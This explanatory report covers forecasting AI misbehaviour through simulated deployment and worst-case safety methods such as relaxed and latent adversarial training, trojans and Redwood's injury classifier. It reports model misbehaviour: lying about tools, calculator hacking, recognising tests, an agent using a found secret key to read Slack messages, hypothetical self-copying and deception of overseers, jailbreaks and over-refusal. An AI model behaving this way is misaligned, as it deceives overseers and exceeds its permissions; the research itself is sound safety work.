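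Before they looked at how GPT-5.4 behaved in use, the researchers registered three hypotheses:

- The forecasts are more accurate than assuming that every rate stays where it was with the previous model.
- They are more accurate than forecasts from OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", a set of real prompts on which earlier models misbehaved.
- No new kind of misaligned behaviour appears in about 0.003% or more of ChatGPT's replies.

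OpenAI uses the Challenging Prompts in its launch decisions, but a model fails far more often on hard prompts than in normal use. To convert one failure rate into the other, the researchers fitted a line for each category relating the logarithms of the two rates across the three earlier models. They could do this for nine of the disallowed-content categories.

To compare the forecasts, they used the negative log-likelihood. If a misbehaviour appears in K of N replies and the forecast rate was p, the score is

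−[K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p)]

A lower score is better because it means the observed count was less surprising given the forecast. The researchers averaged this score over the categories, so a large miss on a common misbehaviour raises the average much more than a proportionally equal miss on a rare one.

### What the forecasts got right and wrong

Knowing which problems will get worse helps developers decide whether to launch a model. Across three releases, Williams and colleagues looked at the disallowed-content categories whose real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of change in 92% of these cases, compared with 54% for the Challenging Prompts. Across all categories that changed this much, including the dishonest behaviours, it was right 84% of the time.

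The comparison covers only 13 cases, of which the simulation got 12 right and the hard prompts 7. Three of the hard prompts' six misses concern extremism, where every model had a failure rate of zero on the test set, so the prompts gave no direction. Without extremism, the simulation got 9 of 10 right and the hard prompts 7. The simulation is still ahead, and the extremism cases show a weakness of fixed test sets, but the gap between the methods is less certain than the percentages suggest.

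The predicted and actual rates also had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, over 60 pairs of category and release. Some of this correlation is easy to achieve, because certain misbehaviours are always much more common than others and any forecast that ranks them roughly correctly will correlate well with the outcome. For example, GPT-5.4 knowingly presented false information as true in 322 of every 100,000 replies, and gave unsafe help with self-harm in fewer than 4. The published rates for GPT-5.4 give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for reusing GPT-5.2's rates.

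It is therefore not surprising that the simulation failed to beat the assumption of no change. The test gave a p-value of 0.66, when support for the hypothesis would normally require a value below 0.05. Some of the forecasts were nevertheless very good, as these rates per 100,000 replies show:

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
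| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

A developer who assumed no change would have missed the threefold rise in lying about tools, but would have predicted fabricated facts much better than the simulation, which expected them to halve. These two categories are so common that they largely determine the average score. If only fabricated facts had been left out, the simulation would have had the better average.

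The simulation forecast rates more accurately than last month's figures did in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9. When a rate barely changes, last month's figure is already a good forecast, and any constant bias in the simulation makes its forecast worse. The simulation is therefore most useful for large changes, which are the ones a developer most needs to be warned about. However, the developer does not know before release which categories will change, and a forecast of a large change may be wrong.

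The simulation gave better rate estimates than the Challenging Prompts did in 6 of 9 categories, with a p-value of 0.047. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the p-value changed as the researchers revised their work. The forecasts they registered on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4 came out, gave 0.13. After the release, but still without having seen the outcomes, they made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts, which gave 0.006. They then corrected a mistake in their baseline calculation, which raised the value to 0.047. Williams and colleagues report all three values and do not treat the last as confirmation. The only forecasts they made entirely before release did not clearly beat either baseline.

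The hypothesis about new misbehaviour held up, since an audit of GPT-5.4's real conversations found no new kind. The 0.003% threshold follows from the sample size. A behaviour at that rate would appear about 20 times in 700,000 conversations, with about a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. The researchers assumed that their audit catches every behaviour that appears at least ten times and that there are at most ten new kinds to find, which keeps the total chance of missing one below 5%. The only evidence for the audit's sensitivity is that it found calculator hacking, which was fairly common in GPT-5.1, when they ran it on a simulation of that model's release. Failures much rarer than 0.003% will usually not be in the sample.

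### Why the largest errors occurred

The simulation predicted that calculator hacking would almost disappear with GPT-5.4, but its rate tripled. The forecast of 1.7 per 100,000 was about 21 times too low. Williams and colleagues write that errors of this size limit how far anyone can rely on the method in its current form.

A forecast like this can fail because people send the new model different messages, or because the simulation does not reproduce the conditions in which the model really runs. To separate these causes, the researchers ran GPT-5.4 again after its release, this time on the openings of its own real conversations. The error then splits into two factors:

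forecast ÷ observed rate = (forecast ÷ rerun) × (rerun ÷ observed rate)

The forecast and the rerun use the same model and simulated environment, so forecast ÷ rerun measures the effect of the changed inputs. The rerun and the observed rate come from the same model and mix of conversations, so rerun ÷ observed rate measures the error from the simulation. If the changed inputs made a forecast twice too high and the simulation made it twice too low, the two errors would cancel and the forecast would match the observed rate.

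Inaccurate simulation caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect simulation, the largest error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5, so the simulation must account for a factor of at least eight in the error for calculator hacking. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that they ran the model with different software from the real product's, which they have since corrected. Tools are another source of error, because a simulated web search or file read may not return what the real one would.

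The inputs changed between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, but replaying the old ones reduced accuracy less than running the model in slightly wrong conditions did. This is fairly encouraging for anyone worried about distribution shift, because engineers can work on those conditions but can't control what people type. However, the two sets of conversations came from the same product and were only a few months apart, so this was an easy test of whether old inputs can stand in for new ones.

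Misbehaviour rates also change while a model is in service. In a typical category, the rate varied more from week to week within one deployment than between one model and the next. A new model made the larger difference only in the categories whose rates changed most. Some of the weekly variation may have come from OpenAI's adjustments to the models' standing instructions during these periods. The researchers had sampled from long periods to cover more kinds of use, but concluded that sampling from the most recent weeks might have worked better.

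OpenAI still publishes such forecasts in its system cards, the testing documents it releases with its models. For GPT-5.6 Sol, released in mid-2026, OpenAI ran both the new model and GPT-5.5 in the same simulation. The comparison between them is correct even if the simulation shows half the true rate for both. OpenAI predicted that the new model would make about 30% fewer false claims of completed work and have 10% fewer cases of concealed uncertainty. It could not fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had changed the simulation so much since making them. The fifth step of the procedure requires the measuring method to stay the same long enough to be used twice.

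### Simulating the tools of an agent

Realism is hardest to achieve for agents, which may call hundreds of tools in a single task. An agent that edits files and sends network requests changes its environment, and developers can rarely restore that environment exactly. They also cannot run an untested model on live systems, since it might cause the damage they are trying to predict.

Williams and colleagues used another language model to simulate the tools. They tested this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex, the company's coding agent. The simulator had the record of the original task, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool calls and responses, and read-only access to network services. When the agent repeats a call from the original task, the simulator can return the original result. When the agent runs a command that needs no outside connection,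 the simulator can run it on the copied code and return the output.

A judge model then saw a real and a simulated version of the same piece of work and had to pick the real one. Without the extra help, it picked the simulated version 11.6% of the time. With all four kinds of help, this rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The researchers had tuned both the simulation and the judge over eight rounds. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) also reports that when GPT-5.4 redid its own tasks in this way, its misbehaviour rates roughly matched the real ones, within the margin of error.

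Later results were somewhat less convincing. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the judge, the simulated version won 42% of the time for GPT-5.6 Sol itself and 42.6% for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. The judge and the agents had both changed, so this does not prove that the simulation got worse. The simulation also predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would take seriously unwanted actions, such as deleting cloud data without asking, more often than GPT-5.5, and OpenAI saw an increase of similar size when it monitored its employees' use of the model.

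The simulation predicted that Astra would take fewer of these serious actions than GPT-5.6 Sol. On 54,218 tasks, monitors flagged 34 by Astra and 73 by GPT-5.6 Sol. In one case, the user had asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and Astra found a service's secret key and used it to read Slack messages. OpenAI presents these figures mainly as evidence about use inside the company, because customers give the agent different work.

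Other firms are building similar systems with cruder tools. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes how the digital bank Nubank tests its customer service agents on simulated conversations, 100 at a time, in under ten minutes. Any tool that would change something, such as a customer's account, instead returns an invented response in the right format. The tests caught failed tool calls and a faulty server configuration. They cannot be used to check what happens when the real banking software is slow, or when an action early in a conversation affects a later one.

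### How often models recognise a replay as a test

A model that recognises a test may behave differently in it, and replayed conversations should be harder to recognise than invented ones. Williams and colleagues checked this with GPT-5.2. They showed separate copies of the model a record of its work and asked whether it came from real use or from a test. The copies labelled 5.4% of real conversations as tests and, OpenAI reports, 5.1% of simulated ones. They labelled between 98.9% and 100% of standard evaluations as tests, including coding benchmarks, mathematics questions and tests of scheming. They could often recognise these from obvious features of the format, such as exam-style wording or a request to produce a file called solution.py.

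A model that recognises a test when asked may not think about it unprompted, so the researchers also searched GPT-5.2's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, for remarks that someone was testing its alignment. They found these in 0.018% of real conversations and in 1.2% to 26.8% of samples from alignment tests. Reasoning about graders or oversight more generally appeared in 0.12% of real conversations and in up to 76% of the test samples. On all three measures, the figures for simulated conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of those for real ones.

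This advantage was smaller for GPT-6 Astra as a coding agent. OpenAI found signs in Astra's reasoning that it suspected a test in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol on the same tasks and 0.76% in the original traffic. A mixture of older models produced the original traffic, so comparing it with Astra's rate does not isolate the effect of the simulation. Astra may also mention tests more often. OpenAI found almost identical rates of reasoning about grading and monitoring in real and simulated use. When it counted only tasks in which neither model mentioned a test, Astra still took 57% fewer seriously unwanted actions than GPT-5.6 Sol. That is somewhat reassuring, but a model can suspect a test without mentioning it.

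### Public conversations as a substitute

Researchers outside the large AI companies have no access to private logs. The best substitute so far is WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Its users got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in exchange for agreeing to have their transcripts published. Researchers can also use WildChat to test how quickly a sample goes out of date, since its conversations are two to three years older than the models in the OpenAI study.

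Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these conversations to each of three models. The resulting forecasts were wrong by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent ChatGPT traffic. When the researchers used WildChat to predict which of two models would misbehave less, they were right 63.9% of the time, against 50% for guessing.

Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, extended the test to five models and found that 95% of the forecasts fell within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. That is accurate enough to separate common problems from rare ones, but not for a regulator to detect whether a problem had doubled. Errors were about 37 times larger in six categories closely tied to tools and longer tasks, such as lying about tools or falsely claiming to work in the background, than in the other categories.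 About two thirds of the WildChat conversations contain no more than two user messages, and 3% consist of a single greeting, so they offer few occasions for this kind of misbehaviour.

Even so, the old conversations brought out calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at close to its real rate, although people had written the prompts long before that misbehaviour first appeared with GPT-5.1. Old prompts can therefore reveal a new kind of misbehaviour, provided that the new model responds to them differently from earlier models.

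Researchers can also use public data to compare companies. Sheahan and Carroll replayed 10,000 prompts to 15 models from four developers and asked GPT-5.4 to judge the replies. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that invents conversations to probe for serious misalignment, and the two rankings of those models agreed almost perfectly. This may be because ordinary conversations reveal something general about a model's safety. Sheahan and Carroll also suggest that common faults, such as inventing facts, may largely determine both rankings, in which case the agreement provides little evidence about rare and serious failures.

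### When the past is a poor guide

All the successful forecasts concern successive versions of one product with much the same users. Williams and colleagues warn that their results are not evidence that the method would still work after a sudden change in what a model can do. For example, if a developer lets a chatbot make payments, its old conversations will contain few requests to pay anyone. Testing the new model on old prompts may still expose some faults, since it can use the payment tool when it answers them.

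The best-known case of a forecast that failed in new settings comes from medicine. Sepsis is a reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which makes patient-record software, released a model that scores each hospital patient's risk of sepsis. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted it.

Researchers usually judge such a model by its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who does not. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Epic reported a range of 0.76 to 0.83 from studies at three sites. In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues tested the model at the University of Michigan's hospital and found 0.63. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combines three independent studies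 into an estimate of 0.65, with very large differences between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that results of individual tests ranged from 0.47, which is worse than chance, to 0.83.

Differences between patients explain only part of this gap. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* that using antibiotics as a predictor also contributed. A doctor who orders antibiotics often suspects an infection already, so a model that relies on those orders can look accurate without giving the doctor new information. Another possible cause they identify is that Epic tested the model using a definition of sepsis that was not based on clinical criteria. The original model therefore shows the risk of trusting a developer's figures from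 a few sites, and is only partly an example of distribution shift.

Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can adjust using records of their own past patients. Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems, all of which had adjusted it this way. Its AUROC was between 0.82 and 0.92, while the original model's was between 0.65 and 0.84 at the same sites. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the new version, but more than 100 health care organisations still used the old one.

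Even the new version does not work the same way at every hospital. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, the University of Michigan had to raise an alert at a score of 14, while Emory Healthcare in Atlanta could use a threshold of 37. With Emory's threshold, Michigan would have missed many more patients. At the thresholds that caught 60% of cases, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients developed sepsis. Wong and colleagues therefore recommend that each hospital test the model on its own patients.

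Hospitals can do this because they have records of patients like those they will treat next year. The developer of a chatbot with a new ability has no such records until some people start using it. *Screen Before You Serve* explains that Nubank uses simulation only to screen new versions of an agent, and decides whether to deploy them based on results with real customers.

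## Making a model safe on every input

A bank can discover an AI agent's faults while the agent serves its first customers, because the bank can usually correct their accounts afterwards. But discovering a failure in the logs is too late if an AI system has helped someone release a pathogen or disabled the tools people would use to shut it down. Some researchers therefore want models to be safe on every possible input, so that nobody has to predict which inputs will arrive.

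Part of the case for this is arithmetic. Suppose a model has behaved acceptably on n inputs and will receive m more from the same distribution. If every failure rate from 0 to 1 seemed equally likely before the tests, the probability of at least one failure among the new inputs is

m / (m + n + 1)

The formula comes from Evan Hubinger's *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* (2019), a post based on research he did at OpenAI. At ChatGPT's mid-2025 volume of 2.5 billion messages a day, a model that had passed a million tests would almost certainly fail at least once on its first day. Lowering that probability to 1% would take about 250 billion tests without a failure. Hubinger calls the starting assumption conservative, since developers may have good reason to expect catastrophic failures to be rare. But the formula also assumes that the inputs never change and that nobody is looking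 for ones that cause failure. *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* gives the example of ten smart people checking the plans of an AI system with unintended goals. The system will probably come up with something harmful that they miss, and their success rate on ordinary plans is little evidence of whether they would catch it.

### Avoiding catastrophe instead of every mistake

Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), set out an influential version of the argument in February 2018. He thought that good average performance is not enough for powerful systems, and that developers might be able to achieve worst-case safety if they required something weaker than correctness.

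He distinguishes benign failures, in which the model meets something it cannot handle and performs badly, from malign ones, in which it competently pursues a goal nobody intended. For example, an agent that looks after a company's servers might meet an unfamiliar error. The failure is benign in this sense if the agent runs useless commands and crashes a server, and malign if it hides the error from the staff and copies itself to another company's computers.

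Christiano wants a model that never produces an output that an overseer would call catastrophic. The overseer should be considerably smarter than the model, and he hopes to achieve this through amplification, for example by letting a person consult many copies of an AI system before judging an output. Avoiding catastrophic outputs should be easier than making the model right on every input. The overseer may be able to recognise a catastrophe without knowing the best answer, and a model that doesn't know what to do can stay safe by doing nothing. A malign failure also takes skill, so a confused model does not usually produce one by accident.

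Benign failures can still kill people when a model controls something dangerous. Christiano accepts this, but thinks eliminating these failures in the worst case is neither necessary nor possible. An aircraft maker would therefore still need the methods of the previous sections, even if Christiano's plan succeeded completely.

The distinction is also less clear in some systems. Suppose a system predicts what a person wants, then searches every available strategy for the one that best satisfies the prediction. If the prediction is slightly wrong, the search may find a strategy that exploits the error, so that an honest mistake works against the person as malice would. Christiano hopes the distinction will be clearer for corrigible models, which let people correct them or switch them off, but he calls this hope highly speculative.

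### Three techniques and their obstacles

In adversarial training, an adversary (a person or another model) searches for inputs on which the model fails, and the developer then trains the model to behave well on them. If the adversary eventually finds no more failures, the developer hopes that none remain.

The obstacle is that the adversary may have missed some failures. Christiano illustrates this by supposing that finding the Nth failure takes 2ᴺ seconds. The 25th then takes just over a year and the 35th more than a thousand years, so testing soon stops finding new failures. But a million copies of the model in use would process a million times as many inputs as the adversary could test in the same time. If those inputs were as likely to expose failures as the adversary's, users would encounter about 20 failures that the adversary had not found.

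Researchers doing verification try to prove that no input makes the system behave badly, as was done with Reluplex for a small box of aircraft positions. Listing every input with evidence that the model behaves well on it would make the proof impossibly long. The proof can be shorter if it also covers attacks that could not occur in reality. For example, it might let each value inside the network vary freely within some range, even if no real input could produce that combination of values. Because this larger set includes every real attack, a proof that no attack in the set succeeds also covers the real ones.

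Such proofs are very difficult for large networks, and nobody has a formula for "catastrophic" that a verifier could use. One of Christiano's suggestions is to train a slow but reliable model of the overseer and use it as the specification for a faster model.

A commenter on the post replied that verification methods usually need to consult the specification quickly and without limit, and that an overseer takes a lot of resources to consult. Christiano answered that the slow model needs only somewhat more resources than the model it checks. The commenter then said that worst-case verification may take many more queries than training did, especially in a complex environment. Christiano thought this depended on the property. He said verification might add little to the resources required if almost any model could satisfy the property with a small change and the main task used nearly all the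 model's capacity. The commenter agreed that the number of queries was not a clear obstruction. This leaves verification possible in principle, but nobody has shown that it works in practice or that avoiding catastrophe is such a property.

The remaining technique, transparency, means examining the computations inside the model. Christiano imagines aliens who train humans to solve mathematical problems. The aliens might conclude from behaviour alone that humans faithfully solve any problem they receive. But if the aliens could look inside the humans' heads, they might find that the humans cooperate only because they expect to die otherwise, and would act very differently if they saw a way to escape.

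He thinks transparency is more likely to work against malign failures than benign ones. Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's weights, makes a part of the network competent only by using it during training. A malign failure requires competence, so it must use machinery that was already active in training. Researchers might find that machinery by studying the model on ordinary training inputs.

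The commenter objected that this assumes models cannot generalise well beyond their training data. Christiano disagreed, saying that an intelligent part of a model may do new things later, but it must have done something during training to become intelligent. The commenter accepted this. The argument is plausible as a guide to where to look, but it does not make the machinery easy to recognise. A planning ability that writes a harmless travel itinerary in training could also plan an escape, and watching it write the itinerary would not reveal that danger.

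Developers who repeatedly train away every failure their tools can detect may be left with the failures the tools cannot detect. Christiano recommends that developers, at least those who doubt their methods, treat a single potentially catastrophic failure as a near miss and seriously rework the project.

### Describing an input instead of producing it

A model could behave well until it sees the prime factors of RSA-2048, then behave catastrophically. Christiano used this example when nobody knew the factors of that 617-digit number. Checking whether a text contains them takes only a multiplication, but an adversary would have to factor the number to write the text. Adversarial training would therefore never find the failure, although someone might one day publish the factors and trigger it. A more ordinary trigger could be a future date, supported by news of events that have not happened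 yet.

Christiano's remedy is to let the adversary describe a class of inputs, such as "texts that contain the factors of RSA-2048", without producing an example. He calls such a description a pseudo-input. A model should be able to behave well on every permitted pseudo-input, and the adversary should be able to easily find one on which the model behaves badly, if any exists. Hubinger turned this idea, called relaxed adversarial training, into a training procedure.

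The procedure penalises a model for unacceptable behaviour. Hubinger takes two conditions for acceptability from Christiano. People should be satisfied with a model that always behaves acceptably and performs well on average, and requiring acceptable behaviour should not make the original task much harder. Making an honest mistake or doing nothing interesting is acceptable, but deceiving the overseer might not be.

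Let M be the model and Amp(M) an amplified version of it, such as a person who can consult M. The procedure works as follows:

1. Ask Amp(M) for a description α of inputs on which M is particularly likely to behave unacceptably.
2. Ask Amp(M) to estimate the probability that an input x in deployment fits the description.
3. Ask it to estimate the probability that M behaves unacceptably on x, given that x fits.
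4. Multiply the two estimates and train M to make the result smaller.

In symbols, the penalty is

L = P(α(x)) × P(C(M, x) | α(x))

Here L is the penalty, and P is Amp(M)'s estimate of a probability for an input x drawn from deployment. α(x) means that x fits the description, C(M, x) means that M behaves unacceptably on x, and the vertical bar means "given that". The penalty is the share of inputs that fit the description multiplied by M's failure rate on those inputs, so it is one term of the failure-rate formula. If one input in 1,000 fits the description and M behaves unacceptably on a tenth of those, the penalty is 1 in 10,000. If Amp(M)'s estimates are accurate, the penalty cannot exceed M's overall rate of unacceptable behaviour, and it equals that rate if the description covers every failing input.

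In an earlier version, based directly on Christiano's proposal, the penalty was 1 if Amp(M) judged M unacceptable on the chosen description and 0 otherwise. Developers then had to forbid descriptions such as "inputs that would make the model want to kill everyone", since no model can be safe on inputs defined by its failure. When the penalty uses probabilities instead, such a description adds little to it unless those inputs are likely to exist and arrive.

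Step 3 is the difficult one because Amp(M) has to estimate how M would behave on inputs that nobody can show it, which it can do only by understanding how M works inside. If M is opaque, Amp(M) should remain uncertain and the penalty should remain high. The procedure therefore needs a capable model that is also transparent enough to convince its overseer. Hubinger considers this the most critical condition and says the approach has little chance without it. He suggests inspecting models after training, rewarding transparency during training, and choosing architectures that are easier to understand.

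Amp(M) also depends on M, the model it is judging. If M has become deceptive, its advice to the overseer may be deceptive too. One remedy is to build the overseer from an older version of M that the developer already trusts. If that overseer detects a problem, the developer can go back to the point in training where the problem appeared and retrain from there.

A reader of Hubinger's post worried that training against the penalty could produce a model that merely looks acceptable to the overseer. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), published by the research organisation FAR.AI, similarly argues that a system is more likely to exploit an AI helper when the helper's output directly provides the system's training signal. Hubinger replied to the reader that the check only has to work before the model becomes deceptive. Until then, he said, the danger is ordinary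 overfitting, in which training exploits accidental flaws in the check, and he thought researchers could solve that. His answer depends on the developer checking early and often enough.

### Changing the model's internal state

Nobody has carried out Hubinger's full procedure on a powerful model, but researchers have developed a simpler technique, latent adversarial training, that gives the adversary similar freedom. The adversary changes the model's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers, while the model processes an ordinary input. Christiano had earlier suggested letting the adversary control some of the model's internal computation directly.

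Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, write the objective as

min over θ of Σᵢ max over δᵢ of ℒ(g(f(xᵢ) + δᵢ), yᵢ), with ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε

The first part of the network, f, turns training input xᵢ into activations. The adversary adds a change δᵢ to these activations, of size ‖δᵢ‖ at most ε. The rest of the network, g, turns the changed activations into an output, and the loss ℒ measures how far this output is from the desired output yᵢ. The adversary chooses δᵢ to maximize the loss, and the developer adjusts the network's weights θ to minimize the total loss over all training examples.

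Some of these altered activations could not arise from any real input. The relaxation allows them because the adversary may then be able to activate the mechanism behind a failure without finding the text that would trigger it. The search is also easier because activations, unlike words, can change by tiny amounts. Unlike Hubinger's penalty, however, this method ignores how likely a situation is. It also gives no worst-case guarantee, since the search may miss the worst change and a real trigger may move the activations further than ε allows.

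Casper and colleagues tested the technique on trojans, hidden behaviours they planted in models by tampering with the training data. For an image classifier, they compared it with adversarial training on the images themselves, using a measure that combines accuracy on ordinary images with robustness. The technique's improvement was 68% larger for trojans triggered by a small patch, and also for unfamiliar attacks, but only 1.5% larger for trojans triggered by natural features of an image. With some settings, both kinds of adversarial training made a language model more susceptible to its trojan.

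Later versions steer the model towards a particular bad response. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 3 8B to refuse harmful requests while an adversary pushed its activations towards compliance. Before this training, an attack that writes the beginning of the model's reply for it succeeded 48.8% of the time. Ordinary refusal training reduced this to 13.5%, and adding the internal adversary reduced it to 6.8%. On an older Llama model, the method used less than 1/700 as much computation as a rival method that searches for adversarial text. The researchers still found prompts by hand that got past the Llama 3 model's safety training.

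*Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (Merzouk, Smyth and colleagues, July 2026) reported a version that uses no harmful requests. The researchers took 66 undesirable statements from personality questionnaires, such as "I insult people", and trained a model to disagree with them while the adversary pushed it to agree. Training took minutes on a single graphics processor. On Qwen3-8B, the success rates of direct harmful requests and five kinds of jailbreak (prompts designed to defeat a model's refusals) fell to nearly zero. This is encouraging for covering unforeseen inputs, because the defence worked against requests absent from this training. However, the tests used known attacks on small models, and on Llama 3 8B the standard method did slightly better against some attacks.

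### Redwood's attempt to eliminate injuries

The most direct early test of the broad approach used real text and human adversaries. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, a Redwood Research project, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) tried to build a story generator that never produces text in which a character is injured. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler* (2022), Ziegler follows Christiano in dividing alignment into overseeing model outputs and avoiding catastrophe. The team wanted to study the second problem, so they chose a task whose failures ordinary people could recognise.

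The system received three sentences from a story and had to add one more. A language model trained on fan fiction proposed a sentence, and a separate classifier estimated the probability that the sentence introduced an injury. If the estimate was above a threshold, the system discarded the sentence and tried another. A "catastrophe" was a sentence that introduced an injury and got past the classifier.

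The researchers trained a first classifier on 166,210 labelled snippets and then attacked it in three rounds, retraining it after each. In the first round, contractors wrote injurious snippets that the classifier scored as safe. In the second, GPT-3 paraphrased those snippets, and the researchers kept the paraphrases that the classifier also scored as safe. In the third, contractors used a tool that highlighted the words that most influenced the score and suggested replacements that would lower it.

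To measure ordinary performance, contractors labelled 100,033 new snippets, of which 2,447 were injurious. The researchers set the threshold very low, so that the final classifier rejected anything with more than a 0.18% estimated chance of injury. The results before and after adversarial training were:

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Injurious snippets missed, out of 2,447 | 2 | 2 |
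| Harmless snippets rejected | 25.5% | 24.5% |
| Average time to find a failure by hand | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
| Average time to find a failure with the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |

Missing 2 of 2,447 injuries is a good result, but the first classifier did just as well. The low threshold accounts for much of this reliability. With so few misses, the test could not have detected a modest improvement. Adversarial training made failures harder to find, but a contractor could still find one in less than an hour.

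In September 2022, Redwood Research wrote that it had fallen well short of its goal and regretted the positive tone of its original announcement. After the paper came out, one researcher took about 40 minutes with the tool to write a sentence in which a man's eyes explode and he dies instantly, followed by a string of unrelated phrases about patrol vehicles and spying. The classifier estimated a 0.10% chance that the text was injurious.

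The team suggested several reasons for the failure. Contractors had tried to push the score as low as possible, so they mostly wrote borderline cases, such as a remark implying that someone had slit a throat the day before. This left few training examples of the blatant injuries that mattered most. The team also updated the classifier only once while collecting examples with the tool, which let contractors repeat the same tricks. The classifier may also have learned to recognise the style of these attacks without getting better at recognising injuries. It had not learned much from them, since with an ordinary threshold of 50% it labelled more than 99% of the tool-assisted examples in a validation set as harmless, although most were injurious.

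Redwood does not regard this as proof that adversarial training cannot work, since better training choices might have changed the result. The task was also a poor match for Christiano's argument. The classifier had only 304 million parameters and often missed injuries because of poor reading comprehension, which is a benign failure in his terms. The team proposed studying catastrophes that require competence, which a model could avoid just by not using an ability it has. The experiment is good evidence that benign failures are hard to eliminate, even on a simple task, but weak evidence about malign ones.

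Casper and colleagues later applied latent adversarial training to the same injury data. Compared with perturbing only the representations of the words, it increased the gain in robustness to human-written attacks by only 1.1% on their combined measure, so perturbing deeper layers did not solve the problem Redwood had found.

### What safety on every input costs

Redwood's filter rejected about a quarter of harmless snippets, yet readers judged the resulting stories almost as good as unfiltered ones, because the generator could propose another sentence when one was rejected. A nurse who asks a chatbot about a lethal dose needs that particular answer, and a wrongful refusal leaves her without it. A threshold as cautious as Redwood's would be much harder to accept there.

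Merzouk and colleagues measured such refusals with harmless prompts that look toxic. The original Qwen3-8B refused 53% of them, the version trained on personality statements refused 66%, and the version with standard latent adversarial training refused 99%. A model with a low attack success rate can therefore be one that refuses nearly everything suspicious. The prompts are deliberately difficult, so these rates do not measure how often ordinary users would be refused. In Sheshadri and colleagues' experiment, Llama 3 8B still answered 99.8% of harmless requests after training, but its score on a broad test of knowledge fell from 63.8% to 61.3%. Merzouk and colleagues stopped training after 30 steps because their model began to lose ability beyond that point.

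The search for attacks also takes a lot of computation. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (He, Lin and colleagues, 2026) estimates that an eight-step search accounts for about two thirds of the computation in latent adversarial training. Its method reduced the computation per training step by 29.6% for language models that classify text, partly by searching on a smaller copy of the network, but the models lost some robustness.

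Someone also has to define catastrophe for inputs that nobody has seen, which takes work that is hard to measure. Redwood's contractors sometimes disagreed about whether a sentence described an injury, and the researchers treated "unsure" as injurious in training. Harm in the real world is harder to define. Almost any output could lead to disaster in some conceivable situation. For example, a correct train time might put someone on a train that crashes. Under a definition based only on outcomes, every model would count as unsafe. An overseer has to judge whether the model could have predicted that its action would cause serious harm, which depends on the information it had and how well it could interpret that information.

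## Recognising unfamiliar inputs and acting cautiously

Sometimes a model has too little information to work out which action is safe, however well its developers trained it. Benjamin Plaut's *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* gives the example of a robot that learned to make coffee on a worktop holding only mugs and ingredients. Once deployed, it finds a vase in the way. Its training data doesn't show whether breaking the vase would be good, bad or neutral. The developers could add vases to the data, but they cannot add everything the robot might find, and some of those things do not exist yet.

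Plaut, a researcher at UC Berkeley, argues that developers should therefore accept surprises as inevitable. Constant human supervision becomes impractical as the number of systems grows, and a person may react too slowly to stop a harmful action. A second AI system supervising the model might misjudge the same unfamiliar situation. Plaut instead wants the model to recognise when it is uncertain or in an unfamiliar situation and ask a person for help. While it waits, or if nobody is available, it should do nothing or switch to a fallback its developers know to be safe.

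In terms of the failure-rate formula, this means catching outside inputs as they arrive, so nobody has to predict them. It works only if the system can recognise those inputs, the fallback is safe, and the model cooperates. Plaut accepts that a misaligned model would probably misreport its uncertainty and avoid asking. He intends the method as part of training, where a model that is unsure of its true objective has a reason to ask, not to catch a model that already has bad aims.

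### Experiments with asking and quitting

Plaut and his colleagues tested the idea in CoinRun, a video game where a character has to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level, and the agent collected it about 95% of the time. When researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent jumped over it and carried on to the right wall, because nothing in its training had distinguished getting the coin from going right.

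The team then let the agent hand control to an expert. One method asked for help whenever the agent's most likely action had a low probability. Another decided at random, at each time step, whether to ask. Both did better than a baseline that made a single random decision at the start of each level. Several more sophisticated detectors of unfamiliar inputs did not beat that baseline, perhaps because a small yellow object in a new place is a much subtler change than they usually have to detect.

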